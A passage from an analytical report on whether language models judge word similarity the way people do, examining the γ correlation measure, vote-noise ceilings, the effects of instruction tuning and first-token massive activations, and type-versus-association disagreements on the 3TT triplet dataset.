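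Their other rule, which also fitted the answers well, is logistic and uses the difference in similarity, as the signed score does. They preferred the ratio rule because the logistic one was bad at picking which questions to ask next, but that has no bearing on γ. Their results leave open which rule describes people better. 3TT would be a good place to test this because it has about 25 votes per triplet.

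A logistic curve can lower the Pearson correlation more than the ratio rule does, because it flattens out once nearly everyone agrees. Suppose 88% of people choose the closer target at a similarity difference of 0.2, and 95% at 0.3. With differences spread evenly between 0 and 1, the Pearson correlation between the size of the difference and agreement would be only 0.76, even though the difference completely determines agreement (own calculation). Spearman's correlation would still be 1, so a Spearman value far above the Pearson value would suggest a curve like this.

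### A model can be far too sure

A correlation stays the same if all values in one list are multiplied by a positive number or increased by the same amount. γ therefore measures whether the margins rise and fall with agreement, not whether they are the right size.

Suppose a model's margins on the four invented triplets are 0.99, 0.95, 0.88 and 0.97. Each margin equals 0.875 plus one eighth of the triplet's agreement index, so γ is exactly 1. But the margin of 0.88 on the 13–12 triplet is far too large, because under the ratio rule it implies that 89% of people would choose the closer target, when at most 52% did.

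Predictive R², another common measure, would reveal this. Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019) point out in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* that R², unlike correlation, depends on the scale of the predictions. It equals 1 minus the sum of squared prediction errors divided by the sum of squared deviations from the average, so predicting the average every time scores 0. Using the four margins directly as predictions of a gives an R² of −0.99. There is no reason 1 − c should equal a, which may make this test unfair, but converting the margins with the ratio rule only raises R² to −0.56.

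Fleming and Lau make the same distinction for people, between sensitivity, which is how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and bias, which is how confident someone is overall. In an experiment in *Reducing cheap talk?*, people predicted how well they would remember what they had studied, and some were paid for accurate predictions. Payment raised the average Goodman–Kruskal gamma from 0.35 to 0.46, so the predictions distinguished better between what people would and wouldn't remember. But bias was worse in the paid group, which overestimated its recall by 14 percentage points on average, while the unpaid group's predictions were almost unbiased.

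Bias can still affect a correlation indirectly. Fleming and Lau give the example of a person so modest that they rate every answer as low confidence, which hides whatever they know about their own accuracy. Similarly, if a model's margins are all close to the top of the scale, the differences between them may no longer be linearly related to agreement. If the margins are all equal, γ cannot be computed because its denominator is zero.

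To test the size of the margins, a researcher needs a rule that turns them into predicted votes. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, do this for odd-one-out questions about the THINGS photographs. They use the same exponential rule as Zheng and colleagues, but first divide every similarity by a number T, the temperature. For an anchored question the rule becomes

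share choosing target 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

A similarity difference of 0.6 predicts a 65% share if T is 1 and 95% if T is 0.2 (own calculation). Avitan and Golan adjusted T for each vision model until answers drawn from its predictions varied as much as people's did. Their target was people's leave-one-out score, 67.8%. Changing T has no effect on a correlation with d, so neither γ nor the signed score can be used to tell whether a model needs a large adjustment to T or none.

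However, fitting much more than a temperature can make it harder to identify the right model. Avitan and Golan also let 20 models reweight all their features to fit human choices, then generated artificial answers from each model and refitted all 20 to them. Even with millions of answers, the model that had produced them was the best predictor less than 80% of the time. Computing γ fits only an implicit straight line to the votes, so a model can't get a high score through flexible fitting.

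### How centring changes the distance ratio

Centring the word vectors can reverse a model's choice, as shown earlier, but it can also change γ without reversing anything.

Suppose that all word vectors share a long offset perpendicular to the differences between them, and that they would have equal lengths without it. The offset then shrinks every cosine distance by the same factor. This factor cancels in the ratio, so c is the same before and after centring.

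The offset's effect on the margin doesn't cancel when the vectors have unequal lengths. For example, if the distances after centring are 0.2 and 0.4, the margin is 0.50. Suppose the closer target's vector is also 20% longer than the other two. With a very long offset, cosine distances become proportional to squared straight-line distances, which are 0.52 and 0.80 here. The model still chooses the same target, but its margin before centring would be only 0.35 (own calculation). Words far from the average look more distant from everything else unless the vectors are centred.

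Linhardt and colleagues reported choice accuracy before and after centring. A small change in accuracy doesn't imply a small change in γ, because accuracy changes only when a choice flips, while γ depends on every margin. Comparing γ between two studies therefore requires checking whether both centred their vectors, and over which words.

### The limit set by vote noise

Even a model whose margins matched the population's true level of agreement would not reach γ = 1 on 3TT, because about 25 votes give only a rough estimate of that level. Its ceiling is the square root of the reliability of the agreement index. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues calculate reliability from variances, with a formula that they developed for brain scans but that works for votes too:

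reliability = (observed variance − noise variance) / observed variance

Borghesani and colleagues report everything needed to estimate it: an average agreement index of 0.643, a standard deviation of 0.265 and 25.46 votes per triplet. The calculation has four steps (own calculation):

1. The observed variance of the index is 0.265² = 0.0702.
2. The noise variance of a triplet with n votes is about (1 − a²)/(n − 1). The average of a² is 0.643² + 0.265² = 0.484, so the average noise variance is about (1 − 0.484)/24.5 = 0.0211.
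3. The reliability is (0.0702 − 0.0211)/0.0702 = 0.70.
4. The ceiling is √0.70 = 0.84.

The formula in the second step follows from treating the votes as repeated two-way choices. Noise is largest when people are evenly split and disappears when everyone agrees. With 25 votes, the index has a standard error of about 0.20 after a 13–12 vote and 0.08 after a 24–1 vote.

The signed difference s has a much higher reliability, 0.96 as calculated earlier, so the signed score has a ceiling of about 0.98 (own calculation). Collecting more votes would raise γ's ceiling much more, from 0.84 to about 0.95 with 100 votes per triplet.

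Dividing an observed γ by the ceiling estimates what γ would be with unlimited votes. In *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020) trace this correction back to Charles Spearman in 1904. Linhardt and colleagues report values of γ below 0.4, and an observed 0.40 becomes 0.40/0.84, or about 0.48. The correction widens the margin of error from about ±0.03 to ±0.04 at the 95% level (own calculation). Saccenti and colleagues warn that this wider margin can push corrected correlations above 1, but that is not a risk here, with more than 2,500 triplets and values this low.

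The correction assumes that the noise is unrelated to both the model's margins and the true level of agreement. The first assumption is very plausible, because which 25 people saw a triplet doesn't depend on the model's vectors. The second is only roughly true, because chance gives one side a lead even on evenly split triplets, which makes the index too high for them. A rough allowance for this raises the ceiling only from 0.84 to about 0.85 (own calculation). The calculation also assumes that the raters are independent and a fair sample of the people we care about, and no formula can correct for an unrepresentative one.

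A result from Borghesani and colleagues suggests that a score close to the ceiling is possible. In their raters' closeness ratings, the difference between a triplet's two average anchor–target ratings is a human counterpart to the model's margin. Like γ, it doesn't depend on which target is ahead. Its correlation with the agreement index was 0.8. This figure is probably somewhat inflated because the same people gave the votes and the ratings, and Saccenti and colleagues show that errors shared by both measurements can inflate a correlation. But noise in the ratings lowers the correlation, and 0.8 is so far above 0.4 that vote noise can't be the main reason for language models' low γ values.

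### A narrow range of agreement

The ceiling applies only to triplets as varied as those in 3TT. A correlation depends on how much the two lists vary, so the same model can get a much lower γ on a set where the level of agreement among people varies little from triplet to triplet. The statisticians Bland and Altman, quoted in *A ratiometric-based measure of gene co-expression*, warn against concluding that two things are unrelated because their correlation is small in a restricted group.

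If a model with an observed γ of 0.40 on 3TT were given new triplets on which the true level of agreement varied half as much, with the same amount of vote noise, its observed γ would fall to about 0.16 (own calculation). Its correlation with true agreement would fall from 0.48 to 0.26, and the ceiling from 0.84 to 0.61. This would happen even though a given rise in agreement still went with the same average rise in the model's margin.

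Agreement in 3TT runs from 0 to 1, and its standard deviation of 0.265 is close to the 0.289 it would be if values were spread evenly over that range. A narrow range is therefore a poor explanation for low γ values on the full set. It becomes a serious problem when someone computes γ only for triplets with high agreement, or compares a γ value from 3TT with one from another collection.

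## Do instruction-tuned models choose more like people than pretrained ones?

On average, instruction-tuned models choose more like people than pretrained ones do, both in their word vectors and in their written answers. But nearly all of the gain in the vectors comes from two model families, and the way Linhardt and colleagues fed in the words may explain much of that gain. Written answers can understate how human-like a pretrained model's word vectors are, because the model may fail to answer the question.

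### The scores of the 32 models

Linhardt and colleagues tested 17 pretrained and 15 tuned models from six families. The table shows how often each one matched the human majority on 3TT. Vector scores come from each model's best layer, and sizes are in millions (M) or billions (B) of parameters.

| Family | Sizes or versions | Vectors, pretrained | Vectors, tuned | Written answers, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
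| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B | 0.77, 0.77 | 0.79, 0.82 | 0.70, 0.83 |
| Llama 3 | 1B, 3B, 8B | 0.78, 0.80, 0.81 | 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 | 0.48, 0.69, 0.82 |
| Minitron | 4B, 8B | 0.59, 0.61 | 0.78, none | 0.67, none |
| OpenELM | 270M, 450M, 1.1B, 3B | 0.79, 0.82, 0.81, 0.77 | 0.79, 0.81, 0.80, 0.77 | 0.00 for all four |
| Phi | 1.5, 2, 3.5-mini | 0.79, 0.79, none | none, none, 0.77 | none, none, 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B | 0.66, 0.67, 0.67, 0.66 | 0.80, 0.78, 0.79, 0.79 | 0.44, 0.57, 0.70, 0.79 |

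Across the fourteen models that appear in both pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, the average vector score is 0.74 before tuning and 0.80 after it (own calculation). The four Qwen pairs and Minitron-4B contribute 88% of the gain. The other nine pairs gain 0.01 on average, and Gemma2-9B accounts for more than half of their combined gain. Two of the nine score slightly lower after tuning, and two don't change.

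The paper's table also has a row labelled "Models (mean)", with 0.79 for pretrained models and 0.82 for tuned ones. The columns average 0.74 and 0.79 (own calculation), so the row may instead show the scores of a majority vote among the models.

With 2,539 triplets, the differences for Llama and OpenELM are too small to show any effect of tuning. The gains of 0.11 to 0.19 for Qwen and Minitron are far too large to be noise. But models in a family share much of their design and training data, so these five pairs are closer to two independent observations than to five.

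All 15 tuned models score between 0.77 and 0.82, as do the 11 pretrained models from the four families other than Qwen and Minitron. The only models below that range are six pretrained Qwen and Minitron models, which also do worse than always picking the first-listed target. It is therefore more important to explain why these six models score so low without tuning than what tuning adds.

Model size doesn't explain how closely pretrained models agree with people. The best pretrained model, OpenELM-450M, is one of the smallest in the study, and Qwen's pretrained scores are flat from 0.5B to 7B.

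### Bare words and chat templates

Linhardt and colleagues presented the words differently to the two kinds of model. They gave pretrained models each word alone, after a special start token if the model required one. They gave tuned models the word as the user's message in a chat template, a fixed layout that marks who is speaking, and left the system prompt empty. In the examples in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the user's text always follows a marker that opens the turn and the word "user".

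Position matters because many models produce abnormal vectors for whatever token comes first. A few numbers in such a vector are far larger than the rest, and researchers call them massive activations, after *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) put every token in several models' vocabularies in first position. In Qwen2.5-7B, 98.4% of the tokens got abnormal vectors there, though the same tokens rarely did in later positions.

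The first token can attend only to itself, so an attention layer applies the same fixed transformation to it in every text. This turns its vector towards a direction that an early MLP layer strongly amplifies. The resulting large values stay in the residual stream until a layer near the end cancels them. In Qwen2.5-7B, they appear in the fourth and fifth of the 28 blocks and disappear in the last two. Between those blocks, the vectors of different first words may be almost parallel. Sun and colleagues measured cosines close to 1 between first-word vectors in Llama 2 7B.

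Centring would remove the large values if every word had the same ones. But Linhardt and colleagues represented each word by the vector of its last token. When a model splits a word into two tokens, the last one is in second position and usually lacks the large values. The average over all words then lies between the one-token and two-token words, so centring leaves the two groups pointing in roughly opposite directions. A one-token anchor would look close to a one-token target and far from a two-token target, whatever the words mean.

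This could lower a model's accuracy a lot. Suppose half the words in 3TT are single tokens for some model, so that in half of the triplets one target is a single token and the other isn't. If the model is right on 50% of those triplets and 80% of the rest, it scores 65% (own calculation), close to the pretrained Qwen models' scores. The real share of single-token words depends on the model's vocabulary, so this example shows only that the effect could be large enough to explain those scores.

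A start token can prevent the problem by taking the first position. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) found that in Llama 3, the first word has the massive activations only when there is no start token; otherwise the start token has them. In the 2B and 9B Gemma 2 models, the first word's vector is normal even without a start token. Neither family should therefore have had this problem, provided that the Llama models got their start token.

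Qwen 2.5 appears to have no start token. A settings file in Hugging Face's *Update tokenizer_config.json to match Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct* leaves it undefined, and an example in its *Gotchas in Tokenizer Behavior Every Developer Should Know* shows the pretrained 0.5B model's tokenizer splitting a five-word sentence into exactly five tokens. A word given on its own would therefore have come first in the input to the pretrained Qwen models.

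It is less clear whether Minitron's inputs include a start token. The settings in NVIDIA's *Minitron-4B-Base* define one, but the software may not add it to every input. Anyone with the model could check by converting one word to tokens and counting them.

Linhardt and colleagues also found a group of pretrained layers whose γ was low for their choice accuracy. Most were residual-stream layers of Qwen and Minitron models, which is a further clue because massive activations persist in the residual stream.

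Some of the evidence fits this hypothesis less well. The published scores come from each model's best layer, and the first few blocks of Qwen2.5-7B have no massive activations. Those layers would have to score low for another reason, perhaps because they have processed the word so little. Phi-1.5 and Phi-2 both score 0.79, which would count against the hypothesis if they too received bare words in first position and have abnormal vectors there. Even if the hypothesis is right, the gain of 0.05 for Gemma2-9B needs a different explanation.

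One control is to give both the pretrained and tuned versions of a model the words in both forms. Oh and colleagues found almost the same pattern of massive activations in pretrained and tuned versions of the same models. If the hypothesis is right, a tuned Qwen model should therefore also do badly on bare words. The table shows what each explanation predicts for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Model and input | If first position causes the low score | If tuning causes the gain |
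|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, bare word | 0.66 (observed) | 0.66 (observed) |
| Pretrained, word after a neutral text | about 0.79 | about 0.66 |
| Tuned, bare word | about 0.66 | about 0.79 |
| Tuned, word in chat template | 0.79 (observed) | 0.79 (observed) |

The neutral text could be as short as "Word:". Results in between would mean both explanations are partly right. A quicker check would use the vectors Linhardt and colleagues already have. If the hypothesis is right, the pretrained Qwen models should do much better on triplets of only one-token words than on triplets that mix one-token and longer words.

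### Written answers depend on size

The vectors of the tuned Qwen models match people on 78% to 80% of triplets at every size. Their written answers match people on 44% of triplets at 0.5B and 79% at 7B. For the tuned Llama models, written answers go from 48% at 1B to 82% at 8B. Across the 11 tuned models outside the OpenELM family, written accuracy correlates at 0.95 with the logarithm of model size and at only 0.17 with vector accuracy (own calculation). The correlation with vector accuracy is low partly because the vector scores hardly vary.

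Invalid replies explain little of this. Only 4% of Qwen-0.5B's answers were invalid, and its valid answers matched people 46% of the time (own calculation), slightly less often than coin flips would. The smallest models can follow the format, but they don't use the similarities in their own vectors when they answer.

Factors other than size also affect the scores. Phi-3.5-mini, with about 4 billion parameters, scores 0.78, while the other models with 3 or 4 billion, except OpenELM-3B, score between 0.67 and 0.70. Two of those, Minitron-4B and Qwen-3B, each gave invalid answers 7% of the time. Counting only valid answers, they would score 0.72 and 0.75, still below Phi-3.5-mini's 0.80 (own calculation).

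All four tuned OpenELM models score 0.00 because every answer was invalid. Their vectors score 0.77 to 0.81, so the zeros are not evidence about how the models represent meaning. Linhardt and colleagues attribute the failure to poor instruction following. The chat format may also have contributed, since a Hugging Face user, theo77186, in *Instruct format*, could find no documentation of the correct format for these models. If no official template exists, the prompts may have used a layout that was absent from the models' training, which would also make the lack of improvement in their vectors harder to interpret.

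### Do the vectors set a limit on the answers?

Linhardt and colleagues suggest that a model's vector accuracy may be an approximate upper bound on its written accuracy. Written accuracy is far below vector accuracy in small models but nearly equal to it in the largest. Because of the gap in small models, they also suggest that these models may contain more knowledge than their answers show.

Two tuned models exceed the proposed limit. Gemma2-9B scores 0.83 in writing and 0.82 with its vectors, and Phi-3.5-mini scores 0.78 and 0.77. Differences of 0.01 could easily be noise. But 3% of Gemma2-9B's written answers were invalid, and it would score 0.86 on its valid answers alone (own calculation). That larger difference is harder to dismiss, unless the invalid answers were mostly on difficult triplets.

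The two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 are a harder test. They are Qwen models specialised in mathematics that were trained further on the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1. The vectors of the 1.5B and 7B versions match people on only 64% and 71% of triplets. The written answers of the 7B version match on 80%, even though 7% of them were invalid and counted as misses. Sampling error can't explain this 9-point difference, and choosing the best layer favours the vectors, if anything.

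Linhardt and colleagues speculate that a model that can work out the answer step by step has less need for vectors that are easy to read. They add that the underlying models' mathematical training could be responsible. Abnormal first-token vectors are another possibility, because the two vector scores are close to those of the pretrained Qwen models. Comparing each distilled model with its underlying mathematical model, using the same input format, would help separate these explanations.

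The proposed bound holds for most of the ordinary tuned models in the study, but the 7B reasoning model clearly breaks it. There was little reason to expect a strict limit. The vector score applies one fixed rule, cosine distance, to words the model processed separately. When the model answers a question, it processes all three words together and can combine information from many layers.

### A larger comparison based on written answers

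Studdiford and colleagues compared far more models, using only written answers. They report 77 open models with 100 million to 42 billion parameters, although their full ranking lists 75. The questions used 128 of the THINGS concepts, such as "lion", "banjo" and "waffle", chosen to vary in familiarity, size, and whether they are alive or made by people.

Each model answered 35,000 randomly drawn anchored questions, about 3% of the 1.02 million that 128 words allow (own calculation). The number comes from theory. Placing n concepts in a space with d dimensions takes roughly n × d × log₂ n answers, which is 128 × 30 × 7 = 26,880 here. The researchers then compared each model with people as follows:

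1. Treat each answer as a constraint. If a model says that "lion" is more similar to "mouse" than to "guitar", the point for "lion" should be closer to the point for "mouse".
2. Adjust the positions of the 128 points in 30 dimensions until they fit the answers as well as possible. This is an ordinal embedding, because it uses only the order of distances and never their size. Keep 20% of the answers aside to check the fit.
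3. Shift, rotate and rescale the model's map so that its points lie as close as possible to the same concepts in the human map. This step is called Procrustes alignment. It leaves the relative distances within the model's map unchanged.
4. Compute the share of the variance in the human map that the model's map explains:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared gaps between matching points) / (sum of squared distances of the human points from their centre)

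An invented example with one dimension shows how R² is calculated. People place "mouse" at 0, "lion" at 1 and "guitar" at 5, while a model places them at 0, 2 and 4. Shifting each map to average 0 gives −2, −1 and 3 for people and −2, 0 and 2 for the model. The best rescaling multiplies the model's positions by 1.25, which gives −2.5, 0 and 2.5. The squared gaps between the two maps add up to 0.25 + 1 + 0.25 = 1.5, and the squared human positions add up to 4 + 1 + 9 = 14, so R² = 1 − 1.5/14 ≈ 0.89.

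With 30 dimensions, a model that answers at random can score above 0, because the rotation also fits accidental matches. Two unrelated sets of 128 points, spread evenly in all 30 dimensions, would have an R² of about 0.16 (own calculation). The human map is spread unevenly, which lowers this figure, but a score of around 0.1 may still be no better than chance.

The best score is 0.492, for the tuned Qwen2.5-14B. The human map comes from photographs and odd-one-out questions, so people who answered the models' written questions would not score 1 either. The score therefore doesn't mean that the model is half as good as a person.

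The 18 highest-ranked models are all tuned. The ranking includes both a pretrained and a tuned version of 18 models under the same name. Their average R² rises from 0.20 to 0.33 with tuning, and 15 of them improve (own calculation). The other three, Gemma-3-270M, Falcon-7B and a 1B model from AMD, score below 0.18 in both versions.

Studdiford and colleagues also fitted a regression that controlled for size, architecture, amount of training data and model family. Tuning was the strongest predictor, with an effect of 0.13 (standard error 0.024), almost the same as the average difference within the 18 pairs. They repeated the whole procedure with 213 emotion words, such as "dread" and "alienation", and tuned models again chose more like people.

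### Why written questions favour tuned models

Part of this effect may come from the ability to answer questions at all. Both studies include the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of the same three models, so the two methods can be compared.

| Model | Vectors on 3TT, pretrained / tuned | Written answers on THINGS (R²), pretrained / tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.77 / 0.79 | 0.126 / 0.321 |
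| Gemma 2 9B | 0.77 / 0.82 | 0.178 / 0.440 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 / 0.79 | 0.104 / 0.459 |

The pretrained Gemma models are nearly as close to people as the tuned ones when judged by their vectors, but their written answers may be no better than chance. Phi-1.5, which has only a pretrained version, scores 0.79 with its vectors and 0.180 with its written answers. The vector and written scores use different scales and words, so only the pattern is comparable.

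The question ended with an instruction to respond only with the item name, and tuned models have learned to obey such instructions. Even with "Answer:" added to the question, a pretrained model can continue with something irrelevant, or with whichever target is more common in text. Such answers put false constraints into the ordinal embedding. If there are many of them, the embedding resembles the human one less, even if the model's vectors represent the items well.

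Sampling settings may also affect the comparison. A model usually picks each next token partly at random, and Studdiford and colleagues used each model's default settings. If the pretrained version's defaults allow more randomness than the tuned version's, its answers will be noisier for reasons unrelated to meaning.

Their correlations support this concern. Across models, R² correlates at 0.68 with scores on IFEval, a benchmark of how well models follow instructions. It correlates slightly more strongly with two broad tests of knowledge and reasoning, at 0.74 and 0.71, so following instructions is unlikely to be the only factor.

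Some pretrained models can answer such questions reasonably well. Falcon3-10B scores 0.406 without instruction tuning, higher than many tuned models. In five of the 18 pairs, the pretrained version scores above 0.29, and all five improve with tuning, by 0.10 on average (own calculation). Instruction tuning therefore likely has a real effect on how models judge similarity, though probably smaller than 0.13.

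Studdiford and colleagues found that instruction tuning makes models group concepts more tightly by category, so that one food lies closer to other foods and farther from vehicles. They interpret this as a change in the models' representations. Tuning could also produce this result by making the answers less noisy, since random answers blur the boundaries between categories. Comparing the probabilities of the two targets, or putting a few solved examples in the prompt, would test pretrained models more fairly.

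### Which stage of tuning helps?

Developers usually tune a model in several stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on examples of good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers, one of which people or another model preferred. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains it on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Studdiford and colleagues measured R² after each stage for four series of models. They reported averages of 0.269 for the pretrained models, 0.333 after SFT, 0.372 after DPO and 0.360 after RLVR.

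The Llama 3.1 8B series seems to have the wrong labels. Its SFT and DPO values are those of Tulu 3, a set of models that another developer tuned from Llama. Its "base" value equals that of the finished Tulu 3 model, and its "RLVR" value equals that of Meta's own tuned Llama. The next table corrects this by using the finished Tulu 3 model as the RLVR stage and leaving out Meta's version.

| Series | Pretrained | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
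|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instella 3B | 0.241 | 0.293 | 0.374 | none |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.179 | 0.347 | 0.357 | 0.241 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.299 | 0.392 | 0.406 | 0.414 |
| Tulu 3 8B | no value | 0.301 | 0.352 | 0.358 |

The correction makes SFT look more important. In the three series with a pretrained score, SFT adds 0.10 on average, compared with 0.06 in the published averages (own calculation). DPO raises the score in all four series, but by only 0.01 in the two OLMo models. RLVR adds less than 0.01 in two series and lowers the score by 0.116 in the third.

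We would expect a large gain from SFT if tuning mainly teaches models to answer in the right form, because SFT is when a model is first trained on many questions with answers. Such a gain would also fit a real change in how models judge similarity. The DPO gains for Instella and Tulu are harder to explain by format alone, since both models had already been through SFT.

Pretraining can make as much difference as tuning. Instella's R² rose from 0.106 after the first of its two pretraining stages to 0.241 after the second. This gain of 0.135 is about equal to the average effect of instruction tuning.

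### Larger and newer models

Linhardt and colleagues tested no models larger than 9B, and written scores were still rising at that size. The larger models ranked by Studdiford and colleagues suggest that the rise soon levels off. Tuned Gemma 3 models score 0.085 at 270M, 0.438 at 4B, 0.431 at 12B and 0.460 at 27B. Tuned Gemma 2 models score 0.321 at 2B, 0.440 at 9B and 0.433 at 27B. Model size has a correlation of 0.45 with R², but is not a significant predictor once the regression includes the other properties. The two studies are compatible if a model needs a few billion parameters to answer such questions well and gains little from more.

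Newer models don't clearly do better either. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B score 0.388 and 0.337, below the older Qwen2.5-7B at 0.459. The tuned 27B Gemma 3 model scores 0.460, slightly above the tuned 27B Gemma 2 model at 0.433.

The ranking also lists "gpt-oss-20b", the name of an open OpenAI model, at only 0.087. That score may belong to another model, because the paper's list of models cites the 2022 GPT-NeoX-20B report for "gpt-oss-20b".

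## Do people and models mean the same thing by "similar"?

Choice accuracy treats the human majority choice as correct, which assumes that people and models are answering the same question. But "closer in meaning" can refer to more than one kind of closeness. If people judge by one kind and a model by another, they will disagree even when both know the words equally well.

### Two kinds of closeness

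*Semantic Relatedness and Taxonomic Word Embeddings* (2020) separates taxonomic relations from other relations between words. Two things are taxonomically related, or similar in type, if they belong to the same category and so share features and functions, as cats and rats do. Other words are related by association because they occur together, like "cat" and "meow".

Raters in 3TT can judge words by shared features, as with "cup" and "mug", or by whether they go together, as with "cup" and "coffee". Borghesani and colleagues make no explicit distinction between the two, and argue that a task favouring one would miss part of what people know about words. They modelled 3TT on clinical tests of associative knowledge, and their abstract describes the task as choosing the target "more closely associated" with the anchor, but the question raters answered could suggest either kind of relation.

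### Triplets on which the models oppose people

Linhardt and colleagues give three lists of triplets on which people agreed strongly and the models chose the other target. The lists cover the vectors of pretrained models, the vectors of tuned models and written answers, with ten triplets in each. Every model disagreed with people in the two vector lists, while one model sided with people in the third. Four triplets appear in both vector lists, so there are 26 different triplets in total.

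The researchers suggested, based on three of the triplets, that people sometimes choose by association where models more often choose by type. One triplet was "cat", "rat" and "meow". In the second, people chose "lint" for "dryer" and the models chose "dishwasher". In the third, people chose "pier" for "surfboard" and the models chose "toothbrush". The next table adds eight other triplets from the lists. Its last column gives this report's own classifications, in the order of the targets.

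| Anchor | Targets | Where models opposed people | Link to the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | rat / meow | pretrained vectors | type / association |
| dryer | lint / dishwasher | pretrained vectors | association / type |
| surfboard | pier / toothbrush | pretrained and tuned vectors | association / type, barely |
| baseball | outfielder / cricket | pretrained and tuned vectors | association / type |
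| kite | paraglider / string | written answers | type / association |
| thumbtack | corkboard / prong | written answers | association / type |
| box | picture / tupperware | tuned vectors | association / type |
| train | training / railroad | tuned vectors | spelling / association |
| hanger | hangar / garter | tuned vectors | spelling / type |
| root | woody / proxy | pretrained vectors | plants / computing |
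| retainer | solicitor / spacer | written answers | law / dentistry |

"Baseball", "kite" and "thumbtack" fit the suggestion if people chose "outfielder", "string" and "corkboard", which seems likely. "Box" probably contradicts it, because it is hard to imagine that a strong majority chose "picture". People must have judged similarity by type in that case, and the models by something else.

The last four triplets don't pit type against association. On "hanger", either people or the models chose a word that merely looks like the anchor. On "root" and "retainer", people and the models seem to have used different senses of the word. In their study of THINGS concepts, Studdiford and colleagues also found that models matched people less well on words with several meanings.

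Even the best examples might reflect similar spelling rather than similar meaning. "Cat" and "rat" differ by one letter, and "dryer" and "dishwasher" both end in "er". Because Linhardt and colleagues used the vector of each word's last token, two words that end in the same token might appear closer in meaning than they are. Replacing "rat" with "hamster" would be an easy way to check. "Surfboard" and "toothbrush" are of the same type only in that both are manufactured objects.

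Linhardt and colleagues say that ten examples are too few to support strong conclusions. They make up about 2% of the errors of a model with an accuracy of 0.82 (own calculation). All the models also share these ten errors, which may therefore differ from a model's other errors.

### A test that would settle it

The researchers leave a larger, quantitative comparison to future work. It could go like this:

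1. Rate every anchor–target pair twice, once for type and once for association.
2. Keep the triplets in which one target clearly wins on type and the other on association.
3. Drop those in which a target resembles the anchor in spelling or fits only one of its senses.
4. Among the remaining triplets on which a model opposes the human majority, count how often people went by association and the model by type, and how often it was the other way round.

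The fourth step matters most, because a list of cases in one direction doesn't show how many there are in the other. Suppose 200 triplets remain and a model disagrees with people on 60 of them. If neither side leaned towards association more than the other, the 60 would split about evenly, and either count would rarely fall outside 22 to 38 by chance (own calculation). A split of 45 to 15 would be strong evidence for the suggestion.

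Some of the ratings could come from existing material. 3TT includes each word's synonyms and broader and narrower terms from WordNet, a dictionary-like database, which would help to identify pairs of the same type. *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (2026) has a language model write a short reason for each pair, then score it separately for type and association. Human ratings would be safer, since a model's scores could have the same bias that the test is meant to detect.

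*Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (2026) already uses a similar test for small models. It compares a word's vector with those of a word from the same category, an associated word from another category and an unrelated word. The unrelated word is useful because a model that doesn't separate it from the other two hasn't learned the words well enough to show a preference between category and association. The test counts the same-category word as correct, but a comparison with people should not treat either the same-category word or the associated word as an error.

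### What people go by

People don't seem to use the same kind of closeness in every judgement. In *Evaluating human-like similarity biases at every scale in Large Language Models*, De Deyne (2024) reanalysed three sets of 100 triplets, each judged by 40 people who picked the most related pair. One set had concrete words from the same category, such as fruits, and another had abstract words from the same category. The third combined random words with little in common, such as "hyena", "radish" and "somersault".

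GPT-4 rated every pair of words from 0 to 20, once for relatedness and once for similarity. For similarity, it had to judge whether the two words are the same type of thing. The instructions gave "dog" and "bone" as an example of a pair that rates 13 for relatedness but only 2 for similarity. De Deyne then measured how much each rating helped to predict people's choices. Similarity helped more for the concrete words, and relatedness for the random ones.

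This makes sense, because fruits all share a category and pairs of them differ in how many features they share. Random words rarely share a category, so people have to look for a situation that links them. When people explained their choices in an earlier study that De Deyne cites, most of the explanations were about things that go together. Explanations based on features or categories were more common for sets of animals or artefacts. The instructions may have contributed, since they told people to think of relatedness broadly.

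The random words also show that people can answer a vague question consistently. The split-half reliability of their choices on these words exceeded 0.90. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's choices at 0.84 for random words, 0.81 for concrete words and 0.77 for abstract words. Word2vec, an older static embedding, reached only 0.52 on the random words.

In *AI‐Enhanced Semantic Feature Norms for 786 Concepts*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) tested how well shared features predict human choices. Fifty people listed features of everyday objects. People tend to list "has a long neck" for giraffes and swans but not for beer bottles, although most agree that beer bottles have long necks too. The researchers therefore had two language models judge which of about 8,200 features apply to each object, which raised the average number of features per object from about 20 to about 700.

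They then built 1,424 triplets on which the original and the extended lists gave opposite answers, and 31 students judged them. The majority sided with the extended lists on 86.2% of the triplets and with the original lists on 13.8%. FastText vectors matched the majority on 60.4%.

People can clearly judge similarity by shared features, and the models' answers about features captured much of what people went by. But the original feature lists were a weak baseline. They put "accordion" closer to "geyser" than to "flute", presumably because 78% of their features belonged to a single object, which left little overlap to compare. The result also doesn't show what people do when an associated word is available, because "flute" is the same type of thing as "accordion" and "geyser" is unrelated to it.

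Some human choices depend on neither kind of closeness. In *Concreteness is inherent to human and language model word meaning*, Wiebers, Iaia and colleagues gave 40 German speakers 9,880 odd-one-out triplets, exactly the number of triplets that 40 words can form (own calculation). FastText distances predicted the answers significantly better when the researchers added each word's concreteness. Adding word frequency, length or spelling didn't help in the same way.

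People therefore tend to group concrete words with concrete ones and abstract words with abstract ones. Wiebers and colleagues conclude that language models do this too, but the improvement from adding concreteness suggests that fastText captures it less fully than people do. The effect is probably small in 3TT, where most triplets contain only concrete nouns.

### What models go by

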